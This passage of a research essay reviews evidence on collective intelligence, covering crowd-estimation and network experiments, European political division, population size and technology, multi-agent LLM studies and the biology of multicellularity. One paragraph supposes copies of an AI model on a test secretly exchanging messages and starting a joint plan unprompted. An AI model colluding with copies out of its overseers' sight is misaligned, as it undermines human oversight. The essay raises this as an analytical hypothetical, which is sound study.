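Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average and the truth. Average individual error is the mean squared distance between each estimate and the truth, and diversity is the mean squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 70, 100 and 160. Their average is 110, so the collective error is 100, which equals the average individual error of 1,500 minus the diversity of 1,400. If each person moves halfway towards the average, the guesses become 90, 105 and 135. Average individual error falls to 450 and diversity to 350, but the collective error is still 100.

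So contact helped the students as individuals, since their typical estimate moved closer to the truth. But the group lost the spread of opinion that would have shown an outsider how uncertain the answer was. A collective mind could avoid this by recording each unit's estimate before the units communicated. The risk would be greater if its units shared everything from the start, because there would be no independent estimates to record.

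The students also received poor information on the questions where they saw an average, because a few enormous guesses pulled it far too high. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the average first guess was 2,644. The geometric mean, which gives huge guesses less influence, was 132. The researchers judged the groups by the geometric mean but showed the students the ordinary average, because most people find it easier to understand.

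Other work suggests that contact can make crowds more accurate. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) challenged the Zurich result, citing an earlier finding that people improved after seeing statistics or arguments from the rest of their group. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect depended on how far a few people dominated the communication and on how the first estimates were distributed. The Zurich experiment therefore shows that sharing bare conclusions can create false confidence, but not what happens when people share their reasons.

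### Searching for a better solution

Unlike estimating a number, invention takes repeated attempts. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, studied repeated attempts in 256 online experiments with groups of 16. Players searched a desert map for hidden oil over 15 rounds, and after each round they could see where three other players had searched and how much those players had earned. The researchers arranged these contacts into eight networks. In the more efficient networks, news of a good site could reach everyone in fewer steps.

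Groups that shared information did better on average than people who searched alone, and networks that spread information quickly did better than slower ones. This contradicted simulations in which slow networks won in the long run. However, *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) points out that the networks differed significantly only in average earnings, not in their chance of success. Each player also had just three contacts, so the experiment supports spreading information quickly but did not test groups in which everyone sees everything.

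Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, compared fully connected groups with partially connected ones. They asked 144 students in Montpellier, in 24 groups of six, to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. Each student made 72 attempts, combining three ingredients each time. Two of the 56 possible starting combinations produced a new ingredient, and each of these opened a separate path to better remedies. Both paths ended after three steps, and to go further a player needed the third new ingredient from each.

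In half of the groups, everyone saw all the others' results after every attempt. Each of the other groups consisted of three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts each student saw only their partner's results. After that, students took turns visiting another pair for three attempts at a time.

| | Fully connected groups | Partially connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the end of path A | 50% | 91.7% |
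| Reached the end of path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Reached both | None of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Seven groups reached the end of both paths, and all seven were partially connected. They combined the two ingredients and went further. If the arrangement had made no difference, the chance that all seven would be partially connected would be about 1 in 440. The fully connected groups did better at first, because everyone quickly adopted each improvement. But on average they found their best remedy after only 35 attempts. By then, the path they were on gave such better results than the other that nobody wanted to start the other from the beginning.

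Separation did not always help the other groups. In three of them, all the pairs happened to choose the same path, so they had nothing to exchange. In two others, the pairs started on different paths, but the weaker pairs switched to the more rewarding path as soon as they saw it.

Derex and Boyd designed the task so that progress would require two separate traditions. Some real technologies do develop this way, and the researchers give the example of the wheelbarrow, which combines the wheel and the lever. But the students in the experiment could learn any discovery instantly and never forgot one. In real life, small isolated groups also lose knowledge, so Derex and Boyd expected an intermediate level of contact to work best.

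Each student was also trying to raise their own score, whereas a collective mind could assign half its units to the worse path. But it would have to do so without knowing whether the path led anywhere. The partially connected students did not know either, and they explored both paths only because they could not see each other.

### Contact with breaks

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, varied when people had contact rather than with whom. They gave groups of three 17 rounds to work on a travelling salesperson problem, in which players look for the shortest route that visits all 25 cities and returns to the start. Members of some groups could see each other's latest routes in every round, some only in every third round, and some never.

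The researchers then repeated the experiment with a storage button, which let players reload their own best route so far.

| Contact | Found the shortest route | Different routes tried | Average quality | Found it, with storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | Higher | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | Higher | 39.3% |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 | Lower | 38.1% |

Groups with occasional contact matched isolated groups at finding the best route, and their average result matched that of constantly connected groups. Their small lead over isolated groups in finding the best route could easily be due to chance, but their lead over constantly connected groups was statistically significant once the researchers had allowed for differences between maps and players.

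This seems to be because the players had different routes to show each other after two rounds apart. Even the leading player in a group improved most when the others' routes became visible, although those routes were all worse than the leader's own. A worse route could still include a correct stretch that the leader had missed. Players in constantly connected groups were often within a step or two of the best route, but they improved from there in only 2.9% of those rounds, compared with 8.9% for players with occasional contact.

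The storage button removed most of this advantage. Players who could reload their best route made fewer new attempts, and the three kinds of group became almost equally likely to find the shortest route. A collective mind would presumably have an excellent memory. If it could always return to its best solution, it might stop looking for others, even if its units regularly separated. It could decide to ignore its records for a while, but it would need some reason to expect that to help.

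The experiment shows that a group can have the benefits of contact without being in contact all the time. A collective would use the same arrangement if it disconnected its units and later reunited them. But each group had only three people, who could not talk and had less than a minute for each attempt. The experiment can't show how long linked minds should separate, or how many of them should do so.

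### Why the results differ

The difficulty of the task explains part of the disagreement. In an earlier experiment, people in groups guessed numbers and received a score for each guess. *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* reports that when the scores had a single peak, groups found the answer fastest if everyone shared information with everyone else. When the scores also had lower peaks where groups could get stuck, groups were fastest in a *small-world network*, in which most links are local but a few are long. *Learning along with others* (2013) also reports that the best network depends systematically on the problem's difficulty.

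But Mason and Watts had chosen a map with features that were supposed to favour slow networks, and people in fast networks still earned more. Derex and Boyd offer the convincing explanation that an oil prospector could jump to any point on the map, so escaping from a poor site took a single lucky move. The students in Derex and Boyd's own experiment could not jump to the end of the second path, and would have earned less for many attempts while they worked along it. So the number of lower peaks may matter less than how much people lose in earnings while leaving one.

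The risk of settling early explains more of the pattern. Connected groups stopped exploring too soon in the remedy task and on the salesperson's map. But on the oil map, players in efficient networks explored more than the others, as Barkoczi and Galesic note, so faster news did not make them settle early. Their simulations also allow for both results, since the best network in them depends on whom people copy.

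Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran a test that fits this account. In 16 competitions, groups of data scientists looked for better statistical models and adopted only improvements. According to their paper, *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, participants could explore only in small steps but could copy anyone's solution outright. This made it hard to leave a good solution and easy to adopt somebody else's. The inefficient networks won all 16 competitions, in both the average solution and the best one.

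The choice of measure matters too. Mason and Watts found an advantage in average earnings, whereas Derex and Boyd's main result concerned how far a group's best members got. On the salesperson's map, constant contact improved the average result but made the best one rarer. The best result matters more when one success is enough, as in the search for a cure.

What people share may be as important as how often they share it. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate*, simulated groups of 16 agents with different skills. Agents who copied adopted a neighbour's solution, while agents who collaborated used their neighbours' skills to look for improvements to their own. Copying worked better in sparse networks and collaborating in dense ones. Compared with the best member of a group whose agents all worked alone, the best member of a densely connected group did worse on hard problems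 when agents only copied, but better when they collaborated.

This is the strongest evidence here in favour of merging, because minds that shared each other's ways of thinking would be collaborating in this sense. But it is only a simulation, and it assumes that the agents keep their different skills however much they collaborate. Sandberg's linked minds with separate memories might keep theirs, but copies of one template would start with few different skills. The model also cannot directly explain the oil prospectors' success, since they saw only places and payoffs.

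The best way to link people can even differ between stages of one problem. In an experiment by Shore and colleagues, people played a detective game, and clustering helped them gather facts but narrowed the range of their theories. The clustered groups did best overall, although the people in the densest clusters gained no extra benefit themselves.

### Whether groups have a general intelligence

If some groups are better at everything, closer links between members might produce a group that is very good at everything. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) looked for a general group ability using a method from intelligence testing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a single factor called *g*. Woolley's team gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and making moral judgments. One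 factor, which the team called *c* for collective intelligence, explained more than 40% of the variation between groups.

A group's *c* was only weakly related to its members' average intelligence. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and in groups that shared the talking more equally. It was also higher in groups with more women, apparently because the women scored higher on the eyes test. *Interaction among participants in a collective intelligence experiment* reports that the same team later found similar results whether groups met face to face or worked online.

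Other psychologists doubted that the factor exists. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed the data and found little support for it. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran new experiments in which members' own intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. A later meta-analysis also questioned the factor. But Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. It depended more on how well the members worked together than on how skilled they were.

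The dispute is unresolved, and Woolley's team was involved in much of the research supporting *c*. If *c* is real and depends on how people interact, then better links between members could improve a group's performance on all kinds of tasks. If Bates and Gupta are right, the surest way to build a clever group is to choose clever members, as Shulman's superorganisms would by copying their best worker. Either way, we would learn little about merged minds, because the tests compare groups whose members talk to each other more or less well, and none includes a closer connection than talking.

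The network experiments weaken the case that closer contact helps groups in general, because the same link that helped a group on one task hindered it on another.

### Europe's rival states

Many historians think that Europe's political divisions helped it innovate. The geographer Jared Diamond compared Europe with China in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). China's government ended the voyages of its treasure fleets after 1433, and no Chinese rival could continue them. Christopher Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal to pay for his voyage, so he went to Spain, whose monarchs eventually agreed. Europe worked like Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, in which a project needs only one approval, while China worked like their hierarchy, in which one refusal is enough to stop it.

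In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr applied this to ideas. A ruler who disliked a thinker could rarely silence him, because the thinker could move to another state or print his books there. Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in exile in Paris and went home when the book made him enemies there. Mokyr thought political division was not enough without the "Republic of Letters", a community of scholars who exchanged letters and books across borders, often in Latin. Through it, a scholar in a small state could write for readers across the continent. Europe in this account resembles the partially connected groups in Montpellier, with separate attempts and regular contact between them.

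Walter Scheidel argued in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe owes its later growth to the fall of the Roman Empire and to the failure of everyone who tried to rebuild it. China's empire also collapsed more than once, but rulers kept rebuilding it.

Geography may explain the difference. In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues built a computer model that divides the map into small cells, each starting as an independent state. Neighbouring states fight, and the winners absorb the losers. Mountains and other obstacles make conquest harder, and fertile land makes a state stronger. China usually unified in the model while Europe stayed divided. Either the shape of the land or the large area of fertile land in northern China was enough on its own to produce this result.

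The model explains why Europe was divided but does not show whether division made it inventive. That claim rests mostly on a comparison of Europe with China, which also differed in religion, law, trade and much else. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), gave more weight to Britain's conveniently located coal and to the resources of the Americas. India was also divided for long periods but did not industrialise first, and Europe had been divided for a thousand years before it overtook China.

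China's record under a single government is also better than the argument suggests. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), Chinese inventors developed movable type and gunpowder weapons, and sailors began to navigate by compass. Supporters of the rivalry argument can answer that the Song faced powerful states to the north. But the theory becomes difficult to test if both a unified China and a China with rivals count in its favour.

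Rivalry also led European rulers to spend much of their revenue on war. The Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) killed millions of people in central Europe, and some German regions lost more than half their population. In *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng concluded that China's unity allowed lower taxes and faster population growth in peacetime. Unity also left the country more exposed to occasional disasters, since the whole empire depended on one government, whereas independent states fail more often but are less likely to fail all at once.

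Outside threats tend to make each group more uniform. Kesebir (2019), in *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms*, reviews evidence that people unite when their group is in danger. Approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51% to 90% in September 2001, after the attacks on New York and Washington. People also conform much more to members of their own group. In one experiment, psychology students went along with other psychology students 58% of the time, but with students of ancient history only 8% of the time. So rivalry can lead groups to try different approaches while reducing the variety within each group.

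The comparison between Europe and China is evidence about the effects of a single authority, which a collective mind might or might not have. An empire's subjects shared a government that could forbid things, but they thought separately. The comparison therefore applies more directly to a singleton, whether or not any of its members have merged. Rivalry could also do much more harm between powers able to destroy each other completely, and no number of useful inventions would make up for that.

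### Large populations and isolated ones

A more basic disadvantage of division is that it can leave each group too small. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer assumed that every person is equally likely to have a new idea and that everyone can then use it. Under these assumptions, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas. If better technology also allows more people to survive, a population's growth rate should be proportional to its size. Kremer found that world population had roughly followed this pattern for most of human history.

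He then used a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut several populations off from each other. By about 1500, the Old World, with the most land and people, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. The population of small Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, died out. The ranking fits the theory well, but there are only five cases, and the regions differed in their crops, animals and climate.

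Joseph Henrich (2004) tried to explain why Tasmanians had apparently lost technology. When Europeans arrived, the island's roughly 4,000 people had no bone tools and did not catch fish, although their ancestors had done both. In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few happen to be better. If α measures how much skill a typical copy loses and β how much copies vary, the average skill of *N* people changes in each generation by

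−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

A large population gains skill because it is more likely to include someone who improves on the best, while a small one gradually loses it. Maintaining a skill takes about 1,700 people if α is eight times β, and about 4,500 if α is nine times β, which is more people than Tasmania had. The island would therefore keep simple skills but lose difficult ones.

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) found a similar pattern in ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of fishing tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. But the Trobriand Islands had only 19 kinds despite having 8,000 people and frequent contact with their neighbours, while Yap had 43 with fewer than 5,000 people.

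Critics object to both the model and the data. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the risks people face in getting food predict their tools better than population does, and that Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because getting other food was a better use of their time. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) noted that Henrich's result depends on everyone being able to identify and copy the best person, and concluded that population size does not explain the archaeological record. Derex and Boyd report mixed results from a related study of early modern humans, in which new kinds of behaviour appeared in some regions when the population became dense enough, but not in others.

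Much of this evidence is compatible with the case for partial separation, because a population's size is separate from how connected its members are. In the simulations of *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, larger populations kept more kinds of skill. More connected populations became better at each skill but kept fewer kinds, with a sudden change at about five contacts per person. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes how the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa, use 32 medicinal plants although no individual knows them all. They live in separate camps and occasionally exchange knowledge. A population like this is large and its parts are in contact, but not all at once.

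Complete isolation is therefore bad for people, and a group that cut itself off from a collective would risk losing skills as Tasmania did if it learned as people do. But the loss in Henrich's model comes from imperfect copying. Digital minds that could copy knowledge exactly would have an α of zero, so even a tiny group would never fall below what it already knew, though it would improve more slowly. With the same β, a collective of a million minds would gain skill not quite twice as fast as a separate group of a thousand. In a market where small advantages compound, the thousand could still lose most of their share, but they would keep the skills they need to survive.

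## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Minds that can copy knowledge exactly already exist in a simple form. An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again until the task is finished. Anyone with access to the model can run a thousand agents at once, all with the same memories. Genewein and colleagues point out that copies of one model can share not only their conclusions but also the raw signals that adjust a network as it learns, so that each copy benefits from what the others have done. But they note that a record of somebody else's decisions may not contain enough information about cause and effect to teach an observer how to decide.

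Agents usually work together by exchanging text, so a team of them is more like a very fast office than like joined brains. In most experiments, the nearest thing to a merged mind is a single agent that does all the work itself, because each step of its reasoning can draw on everything it has read and thought so far.

### When a group counts as one agent

Genewein and colleagues describe how a group of AIs could be superintelligent even if none of its members were. Many AIs of roughly human ability could form a *group agent*, such as a fully automated company, with beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members. By dividing the work, the group could get around the limits of each member, such as how much text it can consider at once.

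A group of AI agents might coordinate through prices and auctions, in an economy whose overall behaviour none of them understood, or it might coordinate centrally. Human organisations need many layers of management because no leader can talk to everyone, but an AI chief executive could come close to doing so. Genewein and colleagues admit that scientists poorly understand the behaviour that emerges from such groups. They also think that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, since developers tend to give copies of one generalist different instructions. The groups therefore gain mainly from working in parallel.

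*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* proposes a test for whether a group is a single agent. The group counts as one if an observer can correctly predict its behaviour, even when something changes, by assuming that it rationally pursues a goal. The test compares a detailed causal model, which includes every member, with a simple one in which a single decision-maker replaces the group. An observer can make a change in the detailed model and summarise the outcome, or translate the change into the simple model and read off the outcome there. If both methods always give the same probabilities, the simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. If the single decision-maker also responds rationally to some goal, the group is a collective agent.

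The two parts of an *actor-critic*, a common type of learning program, together behave exactly like an agent whose goal is to earn points, although neither part has that goal. Suppose that one lever gives 3 points and another gives 5. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately how many points each lever will give. The actor pulls whichever lever has the higher prediction, so it pulls the second. If somebody raises the first lever to 6 points, the critic changes its prediction and the actor switches levers.

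Anything passes the test for rationality if all outcomes are equally good according to its supposed goal, so a *non-trivial* agent must also behave differently in at least some circumstances. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if no member ever changes its policy in response to changes elsewhere.

The paper also applies the test to five simulated countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, who disagree about how much pollution to allow. The researchers altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict each country's new pollution level by treating the country as one agent. When a country adopted its median voter's choice, the error was 88.6% lower than when assuming that nothing would change. It was 95% lower under a voting system in which people pay for the effect of their votes on others. When a random citizen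 decided for everyone, the method did 9.3% worse than a constant guess.

The citizens in these simulations kept their separate wishes, so the rules for combining decisions can make a divided population act as one. In Danaher and Petersen's terms, the test detects one kind of rational unity but doesn't measure experience. It doesn't measure ability either, and a group could pass it while making worse decisions than its members would alone.

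### Two million agents on one website

In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied MoltBook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment without a common task. They tested whether a population of that size becomes collectively intelligent by itself, which they counted it as doing only if the group did better than its best member could alone. They posted problems at three levels of difficulty from accounts that looked like ordinary agents.

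| Level | Task | Posts without any outside comment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | 2,158 very hard exam questions | 98.4% | At least one correct comment on 0.19% of questions |
| Information synthesis | 103 school arithmetic problems, with the facts scattered over several comments | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts correct |
| Basic interaction | 50 posts that asked agents to continue a count | 70% | 6 of 17 replies correct |

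The exam questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection meant to be too hard for any current model to answer reliably. Li and colleagues also asked the questions directly to two models that often power MoltBook's agents. GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%, while MoltBook's discussions as a whole reached the right answer on 0.14%.

This comparison favors the two models, because they had to answer and the agents could ignore the question. The gap is much smaller for the 35 questions that attracted comments. Whole discussions were right on three of them and at least one comment was right on four, while GPT-5.2 was right on five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on seven. Differences of a few questions could be luck, but there was no sign that the agents did better by talking than the best commenter did alone.

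Li and colleagues then removed the explicit answers from these discussions and showed the rest to nine models to see whether it contained useful hints. Three models did better than before, five did worse and one did the same. A model that graded the comments judged 76.5% superficial or irrelevant and found correct reasoning in only 3.6%.

In the arithmetic problems, which are more revealing, one post might ask for a basketball player's total score over four years, while separate comments gave the number of games per year and the points per game. Hardly any agents tried such problems, though those that did almost always combined the facts correctly. The low participation wasn't because the problems were strange, since conversations across the whole site rarely went beyond a single round of replies, even under the most popular posts.

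Li and colleagues concluded that scale alone does not produce collective intelligence, and their results support this well. But MoltBook's agents lacked a shared goal, a division of labour and an incentive to answer correctly. A company of AI agents would have all three, and so would a collective mind. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a large enough crowd of capable minds will become superintelligent on its own, but it does not show what the same agents could do if somebody organised or rewarded them.

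Agents with a common task might need less encouragement to cooperate. Suppose many copies of one model were working on the same test, found a way to exchange messages, and began a joint plan without being asked. That would show that copies can coordinate unprompted. If some copies refused to join, that would show that copies can judge the same plan differently. But it wouldn't show this if they stayed out only because they missed the messages or were busy with something else.

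### Discussion against a simple vote

Teams of agents often beat a single agent, but they also use more computing power, and a single agent would improve too if it could make several attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, cites results by Choi and colleagues in which agents did better by voting immediately than by debating first. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, one agent answering once was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents who debated were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote among the five agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time.

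Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the same pattern across nine studies. Teams beat a single answer from one agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they lost their advantage when the agent could also make several attempts. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than single agents that could make repeated attempts or had a similar budget.

Part of the reason is that agents must read each other's messages. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and each reads what the others wrote in the previous round, the debate uses as many *tokens*, the word fragments that language models read and write, as this number of separate answers:

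*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

Here *r* is the answer's share of the combined length of question and answer. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the question, the result is 10 + 10 = 20. The debate therefore has to beat a vote among 20 independent answers, and reading's share of the total grows with the number of agents.

Discussion can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In a simple model that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes, a wrong agent becomes right in each round with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. If a proportion *p* of the agents are right, the change in one round is

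(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

This is negative whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, the threshold is 75%. A group in which 60% are right improves to 66%, but a group in which 85% are right falls to 81%. The model unrealistically assumes that these probabilities don't depend on how many colleagues are right. Still, it offers a plausible reason why good agents would gain less from discussion than poor ones. The units of a collective mind would face the same problem if they revised their beliefs in response to one another.

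Voting keeps the attempts independent until the end, much as a collective could record each unit's estimate before the units communicated. But it works only when identical answers can be counted. No two business plans are the same, so for such work Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing a team with a simpler arrangement where agents write separately and one further step combines everything they wrote.

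### One train of thought or several

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that required connecting several facts. The single agent and each team had the same maximum number of tokens for thinking. In one kind of team, agents worked in a chain and passed their results forward. The other four kinds split the question into parts, took different roles, debated, or submitted rival answers to a judge.

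| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Chain of agents | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% |

These are average scores for four models on two sets of questions. With only 100 tokens, neither a single agent nor a team had room for useful reasoning. At every larger allowance, the single agent had the highest average and used fewer tokens than the teams. Its lead over the best kind of team was never large and had almost disappeared by 10,000 tokens.

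Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. On the harder set of questions, debating copies of it beat a single copy at every token limit from 500 up, scoring 45.8% against 42.8% at the highest limit. But Tran and Kiela noticed that a single Gemini agent tended to stop thinking well before it reached its limit. A team called the model several times and so produced more thought, which may be why the debaters won.

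Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's general advantage using the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single agent has in view, and *M* a message that a team member writes on the basis of *C*. Then

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I is the amount of information that one thing provides about another. Notes on a novel can't reveal more about its plot than the novel does. By the same reasoning, a merged mind would have an advantage over a committee whose members exchange summaries.

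The theorem guarantees this only for a reader who makes perfect use of everything it is given, and language models overlook things in long or confusing texts. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the text. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent remained ahead of the chain, but at 70% the chain was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences did much less harm, and the single agent stayed ahead however many they added. Dividing the work seems to help when a mind has trouble telling good information from bad, which is a reason for a collective mind to have some units check material before the rest absorb it.

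The theorem also assumes that no team member knows anything the single agent does not. Separate minds in the real world know different things, like the shipper in Hayek's example who has heard of a half-empty steamer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example in which agents have to communicate. Three agents each see the result of a different coin toss, and the question is whether the total number of heads is odd. They need all three results to answer it, because one or two give no information about the answer.

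However, agents that have different information to share do not always use it well. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, agents running on one freely available model debated problems for which each had seen only part of the evidence. They did better than a set of separate answers that took less computation, but worse than random guessing among the four options. On MoltBook, the few agents that tried to combine scattered facts nearly always succeeded, although those facts were all on one page and the arithmetic was easy. A direct link between minds might help most when the evidence is divided among them, because no unit would have to realise that its own piece was worth mentioning.

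### Which tasks gain from a team

Most work takes many steps, and each step can change the situation. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this kind of work in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, comparing one agent with four kinds of team. *Independent* agents never communicated, and a final step simply joined their results. *Centralised* teams had a coordinator, *decentralised* teams debated as equals, and *hybrid* teams had a coordinator but could also talk among themselves.

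| Work | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line work | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a game | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

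The percentages are relative changes. In financial analysis, a centralised team raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. In the planning game, independent agents lowered the average score from 56.8% to 17.0%.

The agents' records show why these two tasks differ so much. The game takes place in a version of *Minecraft*, where a player might have to make a stone wall. A single agent did this in three steps, looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and making the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check what materials were available and a third to make the wall, but only the third had useful work to do. The team used much of its allowance on messages.

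In financial analysis, a single agent had to go through news and company filings one after another and covered too little. A team could investigate several sources at once and combine the results. This agrees with Bostrom's view that collective intelligence is strongest on work that can be divided into parts.

Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues think that such tasks leave little room for improvement, while the burden of coordination stays the same. The threshold in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model of discussion would have a similar effect. If either explanation is right, a team that helps on a task today may become a hindrance once its members improve, though teams could regain their advantage on harder tasks. The strongest models Kim and colleagues tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5,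 all from 2025, so the 45% figure may not apply to newer ones.

Some of the study's results need careful interpretation. Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. The share of tasks that ended in failure rose much less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times that of a single agent. The researchers also matched the number of steps but not the number of tokens, so the large gain in financial analysis may partly come from extra computing power. In software repair and command-line work, they tried only 20 tasks for each combination of model and arrangement.

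The best arrangement can depend on the model as well as the task. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested agents on writing programs with proofs of correctness. Gemini 3 did significantly better when the work was split into subgoals for several agents, but GPT-5 and two versions of Claude 4.5 did better when one agent worked through the problem in order.

Unlike the distinct agents in the larger debate, the members of all these teams served one user and had no interests of their own. The comparisons are therefore better evidence about how a collective should organise itself than about whether it would defeat separate rivals. They suggest that a collective should work as one mind on problems that fit in one mind's attention, and divide into loosely linked parts for broad searches. But an employer who hired separate agents as needed could switch between these two arrangements just as easily.

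### How different the agents really are

The case for separate minds depends heavily on variety, and a group of AI agents may have less of it than one would expect from the group's size. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, and that this threatens human creativity in the long term. In its best-known example, the models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their responses supposedly fell into just two clusters.

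Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined that example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They labelled what each response compared time to, and neither the labels nor several statistical methods supported the claim of two clusters. They also objected that *Artificial Hivemind* measured similarity by comparing answers to the same request with answers to unrelated ones. Two people writing about time will naturally produce texts more like each other than like a recipe. Schaeffer and colleagues attributed much, but not all, of the reported similarity to this effect, and they left open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that different instructions reliably made the responses more varied, although *Artificial Hivemind* had concluded that developers would need to change how they train models.

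Shared mistakes are more serious than similar metaphors, which do little harm. Tran and Kiela's results contain some evidence about shared mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1,175 questions both as a single agent and as a chain of agents. Both were right on 265 and both were wrong on 714. Only the single agent was right on 124, and only the chain was right on 72. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on only about 560 questions. The correlation between their failures works out at 0.61, and for another model, Qwen3, it is 0.64.

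By the formula for correlated errors, even a million agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 would count as fewer than two independent agents. That exaggerates the problem, because some questions are hard for everybody, and even two unrelated people would often fail on the same ones. Tran and Kiela also observed that when both arrangements failed, they were usually pursuing different wrong answers. An observer could have taken their disagreement as a warning that neither was reliable. Correlated failure is most dangerous when the agents also agree, because nothing then reveals the mistake.

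These figures come from one model in two arrangements. Models from different developers would presumably have less in common, although similar training text could still give them similar blind spots. Developers can also add variety deliberately. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI society could train a specialist on many lifetimes of simulated experience and then copy it as often as needed. But all copies of a specialist would again share the same mistakes.

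So a society of many AI agents is not necessarily pluralistic. If its agents run on the same model, they might all fall for the same trick or overlook the same discovery, even if they have different owners and tasks and compete with each other. The similarity that would let copies trust each other would also make their opinions less useful to each other. A single collective that used several unrelated models could be more varied than a market of firms that all rented the same one.

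## Evidence from biology: bacteria, bodies and insect colonies

Nearly all the cells of a human body carry the same genes, which makes them somewhat like copies of one AI model. Their ancestors were single cells that lived and reproduced alone. Some lines of cells later joined into bodies, and much later some insects formed colonies in which most members never reproduce. People who expect minds to merge can cite both as precedents. Sceptics can answer that bacteria still vastly outnumber humans, at least a billion years after the first multicellular organisms appeared.

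Sandberg regarded the change from single cells to bodies as a natural example of borganisation. The cells of a body exchange chemical signals, and some connect their interiors through tiny channels or fuse completely. But he pointed out that collective forms of life do not dominate in number of species or individuals. This was one reason he doubted that merged minds would drive out every other way of living. He also expected that separate minds would benefit from finding ways to exploit collective ones.

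Whether this is good news for separate minds depends on how cells came to merge and on what kept the unmerged ones alive.

### How single cells became bodies

Biologists call such a change a *major transition in individuality*. In *Geometry Shapes Evolution of Early Multicellularity*, Libby, Ratcliff and colleagues (2014) describe how formerly autonomous organisms become parts of a new, higher-level one. After some transitions, only a few of the parts still reproduce. An animal passes on its genes through eggs or sperm, not liver cells, and a honeybee queen lays nearly all the eggs in her colony.

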